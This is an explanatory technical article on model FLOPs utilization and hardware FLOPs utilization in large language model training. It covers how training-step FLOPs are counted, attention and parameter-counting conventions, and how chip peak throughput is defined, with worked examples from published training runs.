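# Model FLOPs utilization and the hardware efficiency of large training runs

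## What do MFU and HFU measure?

Model FLOPs utilization (MFU) measures how efficiently a neural network's training run uses its chips. It is the percentage of the chips' combined maximum arithmetic rate that the run achieves, counting only the arithmetic the model requires. A run at 40% MFU takes two and a half times as long as it would at 100%. Large language models train on thousands of chips for weeks or months, so MFU has a large effect on the cost. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn et al., 2026), by engineers at the chip maker NVIDIA, estimates that each percentage point recovered across a large fleet is worth millions of dollars. When a developer does not disclose how much computation went into a model, outside researchers estimate it from the number of chips, the length of the run and an assumed MFU.

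An older measure, hardware FLOPs utilization (HFU), divides by the same maximum but counts every operation the chips execute, including repeated ones.

### Chips and their peak

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition or multiplication of numbers in the format computers use for fractions. FLOPs, with a lowercase s, is a count of these operations, and FLOP/s is the number done per second. Many sources write "FLOPs" or "FLOPS" for both, but *How to Scale Your Model* (Austin, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind textbook, avoids this for clarity. Training a large model takes a fixed number of FLOPs, on the order of 10^24 or more, so the training time depends on the FLOP/s.

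Large training runs use accelerators, chips that do many simple calculations in parallel. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs) from NVIDIA or AMD, or Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Nearly all the arithmetic in a modern language model is matrix multiplication, and accelerators have dedicated circuits for it, which NVIDIA calls tensor cores. A tensor core multiplies small blocks of two matrices in a single instruction, while the general-purpose circuits beside it produce one result at a time per thread. According to Pedersen and colleagues, each of the many processors on NVIDIA's H100 chip can do 4,096 FLOPs per clock cycle on its tensor cores and 256 on its general-purpose circuits.

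A chip's peak is the most FLOP/s it could deliver in theory. It equals the FLOPs each processor can do per cycle, multiplied by the number of processors and the highest clock speed. The H100's peak is 989 trillion FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers. The V100, the first NVIDIA chip with tensor cores, had a peak of 125 trillion.

The bit count matters because a chip's peak FLOP/s depends on the number format. An FP32 number takes 32 bits, or four bytes, while BF16 takes two bytes and FP8 takes one. Shorter numbers are less precise, but they need less memory and less circuitry to multiply, and halving the bits usually doubles the peak. The datasheet for NVIDIA's A100 lists 312 trillion FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers and 156 trillion for 32-bit numbers, which the tensor cores round before multiplying. NVIDIA added BF16 in the A100's generation, FP8 in the H100's, and the four-bit FP4 in the next, Blackwell.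 An MFU of 40% therefore means little without knowing which format's peak was used to calculate it.

No real program reaches a chip's peak speed. Austin and colleagues warn that a chip rated at 500 trillion operations per second can easily deliver only a tenth of that if it spends its time moving a model's parameters in and out of memory.

### What happens in a training step

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, billions of numbers that training gradually adjusts. Most models use all their parameters to process each token, but a mixture-of-experts model uses only some of them, called the active parameters, so it does much less arithmetic per token than its full size would suggest.

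Each adjustment is one training step, which Hugging Face's free online book *The Ultra-Scale Playbook* divides into three parts. In the forward pass, the model processes a batch of text layer by layer and predicts the next token. The backward pass then runs through the layers in reverse to find the gradients, which indicate how the error would change if each parameter changed slightly. Last, an optimizer uses the gradients to update the parameters. The backward pass takes about twice as many FLOPs as the forward pass because each layer needs two sets of gradients, one for its parameters and one for its inputs. The update adds very little arithmetic, and neither MFU nor HFU normally includes it.

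The global batch is the data processed between two parameter updates. Hugging Face's playbook puts its usual size at 4 to 60 million tokens, far more than a chip can hold at once, so engineers split it into micro-batches. In the playbook's example, a global batch of about 4 million tokens consists of 1,024 sequences of 4,096 tokens, and each GPU can hold two sequences at a time. With 128 GPUs, each one processes four micro-batches before the parameters change.

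Memory limits are also why chips repeat work. The backward pass computes gradients using intermediate results from the forward pass, called activations, and for a large model these can take up more memory than anything else. A common remedy is recomputation, also called rematerialization or gradient checkpointing. The software keeps a few activations during the forward pass, discards the rest, and calculates them again when the backward pass needs them. This saves memory but requires more arithmetic.

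Large models also need many chips at once, and there are several ways to divide the work, which most big runs combine:

- In data parallelism, every chip or group of chips holds a copy of the model and processes a different part of the batch.
- Tensor parallelism splits the matrices inside each layer, so that several chips share every multiplication.
- Pipeline parallelism gives successive layers to different chips, which pass their results along like stations on an assembly line.
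- For mixture-of-experts models there is also expert parallelism, which, as *Infra Math for LLM Training* (2025) describes it, places different experts on different chips and sends each token to the chips that hold its experts.

All four require chips to exchange data, and a chip waiting for data does no arithmetic, though its peak throughput still counts in the denominator.

### The two ratios

With these terms the definitions are short. Model FLOPs are the operations that one forward and one backward pass require, however the software carries them out. Hardware FLOPs are the operations that the chips actually execute. For a run on identical chips:

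MFU = (tokens per second × model FLOPs per token) ÷ (number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip)

HFU = (tokens per second × hardware FLOPs per token) ÷ (number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip)

Suppose a cluster has 1,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s, and trains a model that requires 500 billion FLOPs per token. (The usual rule of thumb is six FLOPs per parameter per token, so the model has a little over 80 billion parameters.) The cluster's peak is 10^18 FLOP/s, enough for 2 million tokens per second. During training, it processes 800,000 tokens per second. Training at that rate requires 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s, so the MFU is 40%.

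Now suppose the run recomputes all its activations, which adds a second forward pass for every token. The forward pass is a third of the model FLOPs, about 167 billion, so the chips execute 667 billion FLOPs per token. The logged tokens per second are unchanged, so the MFU is still 40%, while the HFU is 53%.

Training logs record seconds per step, which must first be converted to tokens per second. In an example from its software catalogue, NVIDIA trains Llama 3 70B, Meta's 70-billion-parameter model, on 128 GPUs. Each step processes 256 sequences of 8,192 tokens and takes 15.57 seconds, or about 134,700 tokens per second. Using the software's own count of model FLOPs, that is 507 trillion FLOP/s per GPU, which would be 51% of an H100's 16-bit peak.

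MaxText's *Performance metrics*, part of the manual for Google's open-source training software, shows that MFU also equals the shortest possible step time divided by the measured step time, or the measured tokens per second divided by the highest possible. An MFU of 25% therefore leaves room, in principle, for a fourfold speed-up, though the manual adds that 100% cannot be reached in practice.

The formula can be rearranged to give the length of a run. In *Training LLaMA 3 on TPUs*, a chapter of their textbook, Austin and colleagues consider training a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens of text, which takes 6.3 × 10^24 FLOPs. They assume 8,960 of Google's TPU v5p chips, each with a peak of 459 trillion FLOP/s. The run takes about 44 days at 40% MFU. It would take 35 days at 50% and just under 18 at the unattainable 100%.

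### Why Google left recomputation out

Most reports before 2022 gave HFU or something close to it. Google introduced MFU that year in its paper on PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters. *Benchmarking FLOPs utilization on TPU v4*, a short note by Google engineers who measured the company's chips on similar models, also defines MFU as the observed throughput, for example in tokens per second, divided by the theoretical maximum throughput of a system running at its peak. The note explains that MFU leaves out recomputation so that it translates directly into training speed.

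Unlike MFU, HFU can rise without training getting any faster, because every repeated operation adds to its numerator (NVIDIA, 2026). Hugging Face argues that this also makes HFU a poor way to compare accelerators. An accelerator with enough memory to skip recomputation executes fewer operations and finishes sooner, but it may have a lower HFU than one that has to recompute.

Experiments at NVIDIA, published a few weeks after the PaLM paper, show how large the effect is. *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to avoid most recomputation. A few operations in the attention part of each layer, which relates tokens to one another, produce a large share of the activations but need little arithmetic. The method, selective recomputation, repeats only those operations. A companion technique spreads the remaining activations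 more evenly over the chips. For a 530-billion-parameter model, selective recomputation cuts activation memory by 65%.

They timed that model on 280 A100s. One step took 37.83 seconds with the new techniques and 49.05 seconds with full recomputation. They report utilization only for the faster version, 56.0% MFU and 57.0% HFU, but the figures for the slower one can be calculated from their formulas. A step requires about 1.85 × 10^18 model FLOPs in either version, which 280 chips running at 312 trillion FLOP/s each could finish in 21.2 seconds. Dividing that by 49.05 seconds gives an MFU of about 43%. HFU also counts the second forward pass through the layers that full recomputation adds. This pass increases the number of operations by a third, which raises the ideal time to 28.3 seconds and gives an HFU of nearly 58%.

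| 530-billion-parameter model, 280 A100s | Selective recomputation | Full recomputation |
|---|---|---|
| Time per step | 37.83 s | 49.05 s |
| MFU | 56.0% | 43.2% (derived) |
| HFU | 57.0% | 57.6% (derived) |

The two versions have nearly the same HFU, with the slower one very slightly ahead. The faster one's MFU is 13 percentage points higher, and the ratio of the two MFU values, 1.30, equals the ratio of the step times. The derived 43.2% is also close to the 42.1% MFU that the paper reports for the same model on 2,240 GPUs with full recomputation. Without full recomputation, that run reached 54.2%.

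The published HFU of 57.0% looks slightly too high. Korthikanti and colleagues put the extra arithmetic of selective recomputation at 1.6%, but by their own operation counts it is 1.6% of the forward pass and only about 0.5% of the whole step, which would make the HFU 56.4%. The companion technique also accounts for some of the time saved, but measurements on a single layer of a smaller, 22-billion-parameter model show that nearly all of the saving came from recomputing less. The forward and backward pass together took 19.6 milliseconds with no recomputation, 27.2 with full recomputation and 20.9 with selective recomputation. Adding the companion technique reduced the last figure to 20.3.

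The ratio of one to four thirds also converts old figures. A run that recomputes the whole forward pass does four units of work (two forward passes of one unit each and a backward pass of two), while the model requires only three. Google's note therefore multiplies older benchmark results that included recomputation by 0.75, which turns a reported 52% into 39%. This factor is wrong for runs that recompute selectively or not at all, so readers of an old paper have to find out how much the run recomputed.

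HFU is still useful because it measures how heavily a job uses the chip's arithmetic circuits, and it applies to any job, including ones that involve no training. Comparing HFU with MFU also shows an engineer how much of a shortfall in MFU comes from recomputation. If HFU is 57% and MFU is 43%, keeping more activations in memory might raise MFU, but if both are 30%, the shortfall has another cause.

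MFU tracks speed only while the model, the chips and the number format stay the same. For example, doubling the number of chips may make a run 1.8 times as fast while its MFU drops from 50% to 45%, which a team will accept if it needs to finish sooner.

### Other things that go by the name of utilization

MFU and HFU are most often confused with "GPU utilization", the percentage that standard monitoring tools display. NVIDIA's *NVML API Reference Guide* (2025), the manual for the software behind those displays, defines it as the percentage of time, over a sampling period of a second or less, in which at least one kernel was running on the GPU. A kernel is a small program that the chip executes. The measure doesn't depend on how much arithmetic the kernel does, so a kernel that uses a small part of the chip, or mostly waits for memory, scores as high as one that keeps every tensor core busy.

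*Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (Enskat and Wiesner, 2026) reports both MFU and displayed GPU utilization for almost 3,000 short training runs, each on a single GPU. The runs covered six kinds of GPU and batches of 1 to 128 sequences. With one sequence per batch, MFU was around 1% because the chip spent its time fetching data from memory, yet the NVIDIA cards displayed 40 to 55% utilization. At 128 sequences, MFU reached 28 to 44%, depending on the card, but displayed utilization had levelled off near 90% well before that. The AMD card displayed 100% at every batch size. These were small models in a simple set-up, so their MFU doesn't indicate what a large cluster achieves. But the runs show that GPUs can display 90% or 100% utilization at almost any MFU.

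People who manage whole clusters often use "utilization" to mean the share of chips that the scheduling software has assigned to jobs. *Kant* (2025), a paper on a cluster scheduler, calls this share the GPU allocation ratio and gives the example of a job that holds eight GPUs while it waits for data to load, so that allocation is high but the chips do very little. *Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency* (2025), a study of Google's TPUs, calls the same quantity occupancy and notes that an accelerator still counts as occupied when it is waiting for input or running badly written code. The study also criticizes "duty cycle", the TPU counterpart of GPU utilization, because a chip can be in use all day on redundant calculations. Multiplying the allocated share by the average MFU of the jobs gives the share of the fleet's peak used for model computation. If a company has assigned 95% of its chips to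 training jobs that average 40% MFU, that share is 38%.

MFU does not measure how good the model is. The multiplications take the same time whatever the quality of the text, so Google could use synthetic text in its benchmark. The runs reached 44 to 56% MFU, and the engineers stopped them long before the models had finished learning because they only wanted to measure throughput. Raising MFU can even make training less effective per token. A larger batch tends to raise MFU because each chip does more arithmetic for every parameter it fetches from memory or from another chip. Beyond a certain batch size, though, the gradients are already nearly free of noise, and *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training* notes that adding more data to the same step brings diminishing returns. If a team keeps enlarging its batch to improve MFU, the model may process more tokens per second but learn less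 from each of them.

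## How are the operations in a training step counted?

Engineers calculate model FLOPs from the model's dimensions by adding up the FLOPs of its matrix multiplications. They measure only the time a step takes. Multiplying an m × k matrix by a k × n matrix takes 2mkn FLOPs, because the result has mn entries and each needs k multiplications and about as many additions.

### One layer, matrix by matrix

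Almost all large language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of similar layers. Suppose a step processes B sequences of s tokens each. The model represents every token as a list of h numbers, where h is the model's width. It has L layers and a vocabulary of v tokens.

Each layer starts with attention, for which it multiplies each token's numbers by three h × h matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It compares every query with every key, which gives an s × s grid of scores for each sequence, turns the scores into weights and uses them to average the values. A fourth h × h matrix transforms the result. The feed-forward part of the layer then treats each token separately, expanding it to 4h numbers and shrinking it back to h. Korthikanti and colleagues count the forward pass through one such layer like this:

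| Operation | FLOPs |
|---|---|
| Queries, keys and values | 6Bsh² |
| Scores (queries × keys) | 2Bs²h |
| Weighted average of the values | 2Bs²h |
| Fourth attention matrix | 2Bsh² |
| Feed-forward part | 16Bsh² |
| Total | 24Bsh² + 4Bs²h |

Real models divide attention into heads, each of which works on a slice of the width, but this leaves the total unchanged. After the last layer, an output projection turns each token's h numbers into a score for every entry in the vocabulary, which takes another 2Bshv FLOPs. The backward pass takes twice as many FLOPs as the forward pass, so the whole step takes three times the forward count:

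3 × [L(24Bsh² + 4Bs²h) + 2Bshv] = 72BLsh² × (1 + s/6h + v/12hL)

In the last bracket, the 1 stands for the layers' matrices, s/6h for the work of comparing and averaging tokens, and v/12hL for the output projection. The 530-billion-parameter model that Korthikanti and colleagues timed in 2022 had a width of 20,480 and sequences of 2,048 tokens. For that model, s/6h is 1.7% and v/12hL is 0.2%, so counting them differently would hardly have changed the total. Sequences have since become much longer, and s/6h grows in proportion to their length for a given width.

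### Six FLOPs per parameter

Dividing by the number of tokens, Bs, gives 72Lh² + 6hv + 12Lhs FLOPs per token. A layer's matrices hold 12h² parameters, four times h² in attention and twice 4h² in the feed-forward part. If N is the number of parameters in the layers and the output projection together, then N = 12Lh² + hv, and the count becomes:

model FLOPs per token = 6N + 12Lhs

*All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of *How to Scale Your Model*, shows that training takes 6 FLOPs per parameter per token for any weight matrix. The forward pass takes two, because each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token. The backward pass takes four, because it needs two more matrix multiplications of the same size, one for the gradients of the weights and one for the gradients of the inputs.

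The attention term, 12Lhs, covers the two operations that multiply tokens by other tokens. They involve no parameters, so 6N misses them completely.

A count written in terms of N also works for layers of other shapes. Meta's Llama 3 405B has three feed-forward matrices per layer instead of two, and 16 query heads share each key and value head, which makes the key and value matrices smaller. The dimensions in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) give 11.875h² parameters per layer instead of 12h², and 6N accounts for the difference because N is the model's actual parameter count. The attention term stays the same because each query is still multiplied by every key.

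That model has 126 layers and a width of 16,384, so 12Lh is about 24.8 million. With sequences of 8,192 tokens, attention takes 203 billion FLOPs per token, which adds about 8% to the 2.43 trillion given by 6N. With sequences of 131,072 tokens, which Meta used in a later stage of training, attention takes 3.25 trillion FLOPs per token and adds about 134%. The attention term equals 6N at a sequence length of roughly 98,000 tokens.

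Narrower models reach that point at shorter sequence lengths. *How To Scale Your Model* puts it at eight times the model's width for a typical layer with three feed-forward matrices. For the two-matrix layer above, it is six times the width. In Llama 3 8B, which has a width of 4,096, attention already adds 29% to the operation count at 8,192 tokens.

### The half of attention that the mask removes

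These figures count all s² scores, but a language model uses only about half of them. It is trained to predict the next token, so a causal mask hides later tokens from earlier ones. Efficient attention software skips most of the masked half. If the count also excludes that half, attention adds 4% to 6N for Llama 3 405B at 8,192 tokens and 67% at 131,072.

One run can therefore have several MFUs. Meta reported 41% at 8,192 tokens and 38% at 131,072, both on 16,384 GPUs. If Meta counted attention in full, the other two conventions give:

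| Llama 3 405B | 8,192 tokens | 131,072 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Attention in full | 41% (reported) | 38% (reported) |
| Half of attention | 39% | 27% |
| No attention, 6N only | 38% | 16% |

The long-sequence stage looks almost as efficient as the short one under the full count, but less than half as efficient under 6N alone. Each stage's tokens per second are the same in every row.

Halving the attention term fits the definition of model FLOPs better, because the model doesn't require the masked scores. The main argument for the full count is that earlier reports used it. A comment in *Hamilton / flame /tools /utils.py*, a training script published on Hugging Face's site, cites convention as the reason for ignoring the mask. According to the script, the factor of 12 in the attention term comes from two matrix multiplications in the forward pass and four in the backward pass, at two FLOPs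 per multiply-and-add. This leaves out a seventh multiplication, which the widely used flash-attention software performs in the backward pass because it recalculates the scores instead of storing them. Because that multiplication is recomputation, it belongs in HFU.

MaxText used to count all attention FLOPs and now counts half of them. Its manual warns against comparing MFU between programs without checking how each counts attention, especially for long sequences. The manual estimates that attention makes up around 10% of all FLOPs with 8,000-token sequences and perhaps 90% with 128,000, though the share depends on the model. For Llama 3 405B at 131,072 tokens, attention's share is 57% when counted in full and 40% when halved.

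With very long sequences, the full count, which includes the masked half of attention, can raise MFU above 100%. If nearly all of a run's work is attention and the chips perform only the unmasked half, at 60% of their peak, the full count gives an MFU of nearly 120%.

### Several documents in one sequence

Most documents are shorter than a training sequence, so developers pack several into each sequence. Many then add a document mask, which stops tokens from attending to other documents. Meta used such a mask for Llama 3 and found that it made little difference in standard training but was important for very long sequences.

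With such a mask, attention FLOPs depend on the lengths of the documents rather than the length of the sequence. A blog post, *Beyond Theoretical FLOPs*, shows that s in the attention term should be replaced by the sum of the squared document lengths divided by the sum of the lengths, which is an average that gives long documents more weight. For example, if a sequence of 8,192 tokens contains one document of 4,096 tokens and four of 1,024, this average is 2,560. Attention then takes 31% of the FLOPs it would take for one continuous text, before any halving for the causal mask.

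An exact count would vary with the data in each batch. A formula with a fixed sequence length s is easier to use, but for packed text it overstates the attention work, and therefore the MFU, even if it accounts for the causal mask.

### Which parameters cost six FLOPs

The input embedding's parameters add no multiplications to the count, because the model only looks up each token's h numbers in a table. The output projection is a matrix of the same size, but the model multiplies every token's vector by it, so its parameters are included. Some models use a single matrix for both purposes, and its parameters must then be included too.

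The input embedding holds only about 0.5% of the parameters in Llama 3 405B, but 6.5% in the 8B version. Some 2026 models have much larger lookup tables. One table in Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has 51.2 billion parameters, compared with 125.8 billion in the rest of the model. Including such tables in the parameter count N would raise the reported MFU even though the chips would do no extra work.

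In a mixture-of-experts model, N has to be the number of active parameters. Each mixture-of-experts layer contains many feed-forward blocks, called experts, and a small matrix, called the router, that selects a few of them for each token. Beam, a 2026 model from the AI company Reflection, has 501.3 billion parameters, of which 23.4 billion are active. At six FLOPs per active parameter, it requires about 140 billion FLOPs per token. Counting all the parameters would give 3 trillion and multiply the calculated MFU by 21. An MFU far above 100% would reveal the mistake, but in a model with a quarter of its parameters active, the same mistake would turn an MFU of 15% into a believable 60%.

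Other parameters require more or fewer than the usual six FLOPs per token. NVIDIA's *nemo_automodel.components.utils.flops_utils*, the manual page for the FLOP counters in one of the company's training libraries, covers several such cases. Some versions of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 predict several future tokens at once by running the same block repeatedly, so the counter includes the block once per run even though the model has only one copy of its parameters. Some models also have a component that selects which earlier tokens to attend to. In NVIDIA's software for DeepSeek-V4.1, this component stays fixed during training and has no backward pass, so each of its parameters requires two FLOPs per token instead of six.

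Even within NVIDIA's library the conventions differ slightly. The counter for DeepSeek-V4.1 includes the router, while the one for Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, leaves it out, which lowers the total by about 0.6%. Both ignore the part of the model that processes images. (An earlier version put Kimi K3 at less than half its real FLOPs because of a programming error.)

### Layers without ordinary attention

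The attention term assumes that every token can attend to the whole sequence before it. Many recent models restrict this to save computation. With sliding-window attention, each token attends only to a fixed number of recent tokens, so the attention computation per token stops growing once the sequence is longer than the window. MaxText now has a separate count for sliding-window attention. For DeepSeek-V4.1, which combines a window with a limited selection of compressed earlier text, NVIDIA counts only the positions that each token uses. The software calculates scores for more positions and discards some, but NVIDIA excludes this extra work by the chips because the model does not require it.

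Six FLOPs per active parameter per token is a good approximation for these models at moderate sequence lengths. At 4,096 tokens, NVIDIA's detailed count is 105.6 billion FLOPs per token for the Flash version of DeepSeek-V4.1, 9.5% more than the approximation, and 42.0 billion for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, 3.4% more.

Linear attention is harder to fit into the definition. It replaces the grid of scores with a running summary that each token updates, so the FLOPs per token do not depend on the sequence length. Kimi K3 uses a version of linear attention in many of its layers, and the software processes the text in chunks of C tokens. For a head of width d, NVIDIA counts 6d² + 3Cd + C² FLOPs per token in the forward pass, or about 127,000 with a width of 128 and chunks of 64 tokens. An ordinary causal attention head of the same width needs 2.1 million per token at a sequence length of 8,192, even on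 the halved count.

The count depends on the chunk size, which is a programming choice. Chunks of 128 tokens would raise the count by 29% without changing the model mathematically. Model FLOPs are supposed to be independent of the implementation, but here they are only approximately so.

### Operations outside the matrices

Transformers also normalize their activations, apply simple functions to them and convert attention scores into weights. Korthikanti and colleagues leave these steps out, as do most other counts, because they involve few operations. In a head of width 128, calculating each attention score takes 256 FLOPs and applying it to the values takes another 256, while converting it into a weight takes only a handful.

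These operations still lower MFU because they lengthen the step without adding to the numerator. They run on the chip's slower general-purpose circuits and often wait for memory. NVIDIA makes an exception for Mamba layers, another alternative to attention. The library counts their central operation with its own factor because it does a significant amount of arithmetic, even though it is not an ordinary matrix multiplication.

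### The conventions in use in 2026

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses the simplest count. It multiplies the active parameters by six, including the output projection but not the input embedding, and leaves out attention. Reflection estimates that attention made up only about 2% of model FLOPs in Beam's main training stage because of document masks, so leaving it out lowers the MFU very little there. But the report gives the same formula for later stages with sequences of up to 512,000 tokens, where attention can take a much larger share. The reported MFU is lower in those stages, and some of the drop may come from the omitted attention work.

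TorchTitan, an open-source training framework, subtracts the input embedding and counts attention in full. Hu (2026), in *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining*, applies its formula to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with sequences of 8,192 tokens:

6 × (8.030 − 0.525 billion) + 12 × 32 layers × 4,096 × 8,192 = 57.9 billion FLOPs per token

In Hu's baseline run with 16-bit numbers, each GPU processed 18,812 tokens per second, which gives an MFU of 43.6%. Halving the attention term would reduce that to 38.7%, and leaving it out, as Reflection does, to 33.9%. Counting the input embedding would instead raise the MFU to 46.0%. The choice of formula can change the MFU by 12 percentage points, as much as a major software improvement might.

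*CCL-Bench 1.0* (Ding, Oh and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that compares training systems, uses nearly the same formula as TorchTitan. It uses the number of active parameters, but if a contributor has not supplied the active count, it uses the total instead, which inflates the MFU of any mixture-of-experts model.

| Convention | Parameters × 6 | Attention | MFU compared with counting only the attention needed |
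|---|---|---|---|
| *Beam Model Technical Report* | Active, without input embedding | Left out | Slightly lower in main training; possibly much lower with long sequences |
| TorchTitan, as used by Hu | All except input embedding | In full | Higher |
| Ding and colleagues, for GPUs | Active (or total if unknown), without embedding | In full | Higher; far too high if the total replaces the active count |
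| MaxText | Every matrix multiplication, added up | Half; windows counted separately | About the same for unpacked text |

For Google's TPUs, Ding and colleagues add up the FLOPs that XLA, Google's compiler, records for each operation, instead of using the formula. They then divide by the time those operations took to run. For GPUs, they divide by the whole step time, including any waiting. If a TPU run waited for data for a fifth of each step, the GPU method would lower its MFU by a fifth, while the TPU method would ignore the wait. According to MaxText's manual, XLA's own FLOP counts include recomputation and can be wrong for custom kernels. If this also applies to the counts Ding and colleagues use, their TPU figures are closer to HFU.

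## What counts as the hardware's peak?

The peak in MFU's denominator is the number of processors multiplied by the FLOPs each performs per cycle and by the highest clock speed. For the H100, Pedersen and colleagues calculate 132 × 4,096 × 1.83 billion, which gives the published 989 trillion FLOP/s in BF16. For the GB200, from the newer Blackwell generation, 148 × 8,192 × 2.062 billion gives 2,500 trillion per GPU.

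The clock speed in this formula is easy to get wrong because the H100's general-purpose circuits can run at 1.98 GHz, but its tensor cores reach only 1.83 GHz in the formats that training normally uses. Using the faster clock gives a peak of 1,071 trillion FLOP/s and lowers an MFU of 40% to 37%.

Chips with nearly the same name can have different peaks. The H100 for standard PCIe slots has a BF16 peak of 756 trillion FLOP/s, so 400 trillion FLOP/s is 53% of its peak but 40% of the full version's. Reflection trained Beam on NVIDIA's GB300 systems, whose BF16 peak is usually given as 2,500 trillion FLOP/s per GPU. The *Beam Model Technical Report* instead uses 2,250 trillion, the peak of a version called the B300 Max-Q, and reports a steady MFU of 21%. Using 2,500 trillion would lower the MFU to 19%.

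### The figure "with sparsity"

NVIDIA's datasheets often give a peak twice as large as the one that should be used to calculate MFU. Since the A100, the company's tensor cores have been able to skip half the multiplications when one of the matrices has two zeros in every four neighbouring values. The chip then finishes in about half the time, and the datasheet counts the skipped operations as if the chip had done them. The GPU doesn't do twice as much arithmetic, as the reference page *peak FLOPS* points out.

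Ordinary training uses dense matrices, which don't have this pattern of zeros. The cloud provider CoreWeave therefore tells its customers to divide by the dense figure, which published MFU numbers are also based on. An H100 running at 400 trillion FLOP/s has an MFU of 40% when measured against the dense BF16 peak, and 20% against the sparse figure of 1,979 trillion.

This mistake can be hard to spot because the H100's sparse BF16 figure is the same as its dense FP8 peak. A reader who sees 1,979 trillion in a denominator can't tell whether the developer trained in FP8 or copied the wrong line of the datasheet. The H200 has the same peaks, and AMD's *Supercharging AI and HPC* halves NVIDIA's published H200 figures before comparing them with AMD's own.

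Specifications for whole racks need the same correction. NVIDIA lists 360,000 trillion FLOP/s in BF16 for a rack of 72 GB200 GPUs. Hu divides by 72 to get 5,000 trillion per GPU, then by two to remove the doubling for sparsity. The result matches the formula's 2,500 trillion.

### Why chips don't reach their peak

The formula assumes that every tensor core works in every clock cycle and that the clock always runs at its maximum speed. On current GPUs, the second assumption fails even in a test that only multiplies matrices. Large multiplications use so much power that the chip has to lower its clock speed to stay within its power and temperature limits.

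Pedersen and colleagues kept an H100 busy multiplying 16,384 × 16,384 BF16 matrices and measured its clock speed a thousand times per second. The speed varied between about 1,201 and 1,558 MHz, with a mean of 1,352 MHz. The peak assumes 1,830 MHz, so at the mean speed, tensor cores working in every cycle would deliver 74% of the peak, or about 731 trillion FLOP/s, before any time lost to memory, communication or other operations.

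The 74% limit applies to that test and not to every H100. Power use depends on the matrices, the cooling and the chip's settings. In public tests from 2025, which tried many matrix shapes on each chip and kept the fastest, an H100 reached 795 trillion FLOP/s. That is 80% of its peak and requires a mean clock of at least 1,470 MHz. Results for other chips varied widely:

| Chip | Dense BF16 peak (trillion FLOP/s) | Fastest multiplication found | Share of peak |
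|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Gaudi 2 | 432 | 419 | 97% |
| NVIDIA A100 | 312 | 271 | 87% |
| NVIDIA H100 | 989 | 795 | 80% |
| NVIDIA B200 | 2,250 | 1,745 | 78% |
| NVIDIA GB200 | 2,500 | 1,822 | 73% |
| AMD MI355X | 2,300 | 1,565 | 68% |
| AMD MI300X | 1,300 | 668 | 51% |

These figures are for the best matrix shapes found in an incomplete search, so a better search or newer software could raise them. Multiplying a model's own matrices will usually be slower. Long runs can also be slower than short tests. When Pedersen and colleagues had a GB200 multiply 16-bit matrices for 50 minutes, counters on the chip measured only about 55% utilization.

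The same MFU therefore leaves different amounts of room for improvement on different chips. A training run at 40% MFU reaches half the best matrix multiplication speed measured on an H100, but nearly four fifths of the best measured on an MI300X. The GB200's peak is 11% higher than the B200's, but its fastest measured multiplication was only 4% faster, so moving a run from a B200 to a GB200 could speed it up slightly while lowering its MFU.

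For this reason, AMD publishes a second figure, which *Posts by Ben Sander* calls "max-achievable" FLOP/s to distinguish it from a chip's peak. AMD measures this figure for the MI300X and MI325X, along with the median clock speed during the test. *System Speed-of-Light*, the manual for AMD's profiling software, also warns that its theoretical maximums assume the highest clock speed, which may be unrealistic for some programs.

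The shapes of the matrices lower MFU by a few more percent, because they make the GPU do extra work that model FLOPs don't include. A GPU divides the result of a matrix multiplication into fixed-size rectangular tiles and pads incomplete tiles with zeros. If tiles have 256 rows, for example, a matrix with 4,200 rows needs 17 tiles, which hold 4,352 rows, so the chip does 3.6% more work than necessary. On an H100 and a GB200, Pedersen and colleagues found that padding added 2 to 3% on average for square matrices at least 4,096 wide whose width was a multiple of 128. It added about 5% for other widths, and could add more than 50% for matrices less than 512 wide.

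### Why the theoretical figure remains the standard

Dividing by the best attainable speed would give percentages closer to 100%, but that speed changes with the software. The MI300X reached about 450 trillion FLOP/s with one version of AMD's software and 668 trillion with a later one. A training run at a steady 300 trillion FLOP/s would have dropped from 67% to 45% of the attainable speed because the chip ran faster in a separate test. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* defends peak performance as an upper bound and as a standard basis for comparing chips and generations.

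HPL, a supercomputer benchmark that solves large systems of equations, has no fixed rule for calculating the hardware's peak and leaves the choice to whoever submits the result. According to *peak FLOPS*, NVIDIA used the clock speed that an A100 could sustain during the benchmark, 1,305 MHz, rather than the chip's maximum of 1,410 MHz. HPE/Cray used to take the base clock of 1,095 MHz, which made its machines look more efficient. A program running at 40% of the maximum-clock peak would score 43% by NVIDIA's method and 52% by HPE/Cray's.

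### Training in FP8

The choice of number format can change the denominator by much more than the choice of clock. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (April 2025) reported that the company was training Llama 4 Behemoth, a mixture-of-experts model with 288 billion active parameters, in FP8 on 32,000 GPUs and had reached 390 trillion FLOP/s per GPU. Meta presented this as high model FLOPs utilization but gave no percentage and didn't name the chip.

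If the GPUs were H100s, which Meta had used for Llama 3, Behemoth's 390 trillion FLOP/s per GPU is 39% of the BF16 peak but only 20% of the FP8 peak. The 20% figure measures how well the run used the chip's FP8 circuits, assuming nearly all the operations were in FP8. The 39% figure is useful for comparing speed with BF16 runs such as Llama 3 405B, which reached 41% MFU, or about 405 trillion FLOP/s per GPU. Behemoth therefore did slightly less model arithmetic per GPU per second, even though FP8 has twice the peak of BF16. But Behemoth also used twice as many GPUs and a mixture-of-experts design, which both tend to lower utilization, so the comparison doesn't show that FP8 was useless.

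CoreWeave advises dividing by the peak of the format used in training. By that rule, switching from BF16 to FP8 usually lowers MFU even when it makes training faster. If a run on H100s goes from 400 to 600 trillion FLOP/s after the switch, it trains 1.5 times as fast, but its MFU falls from 40% to 30%.

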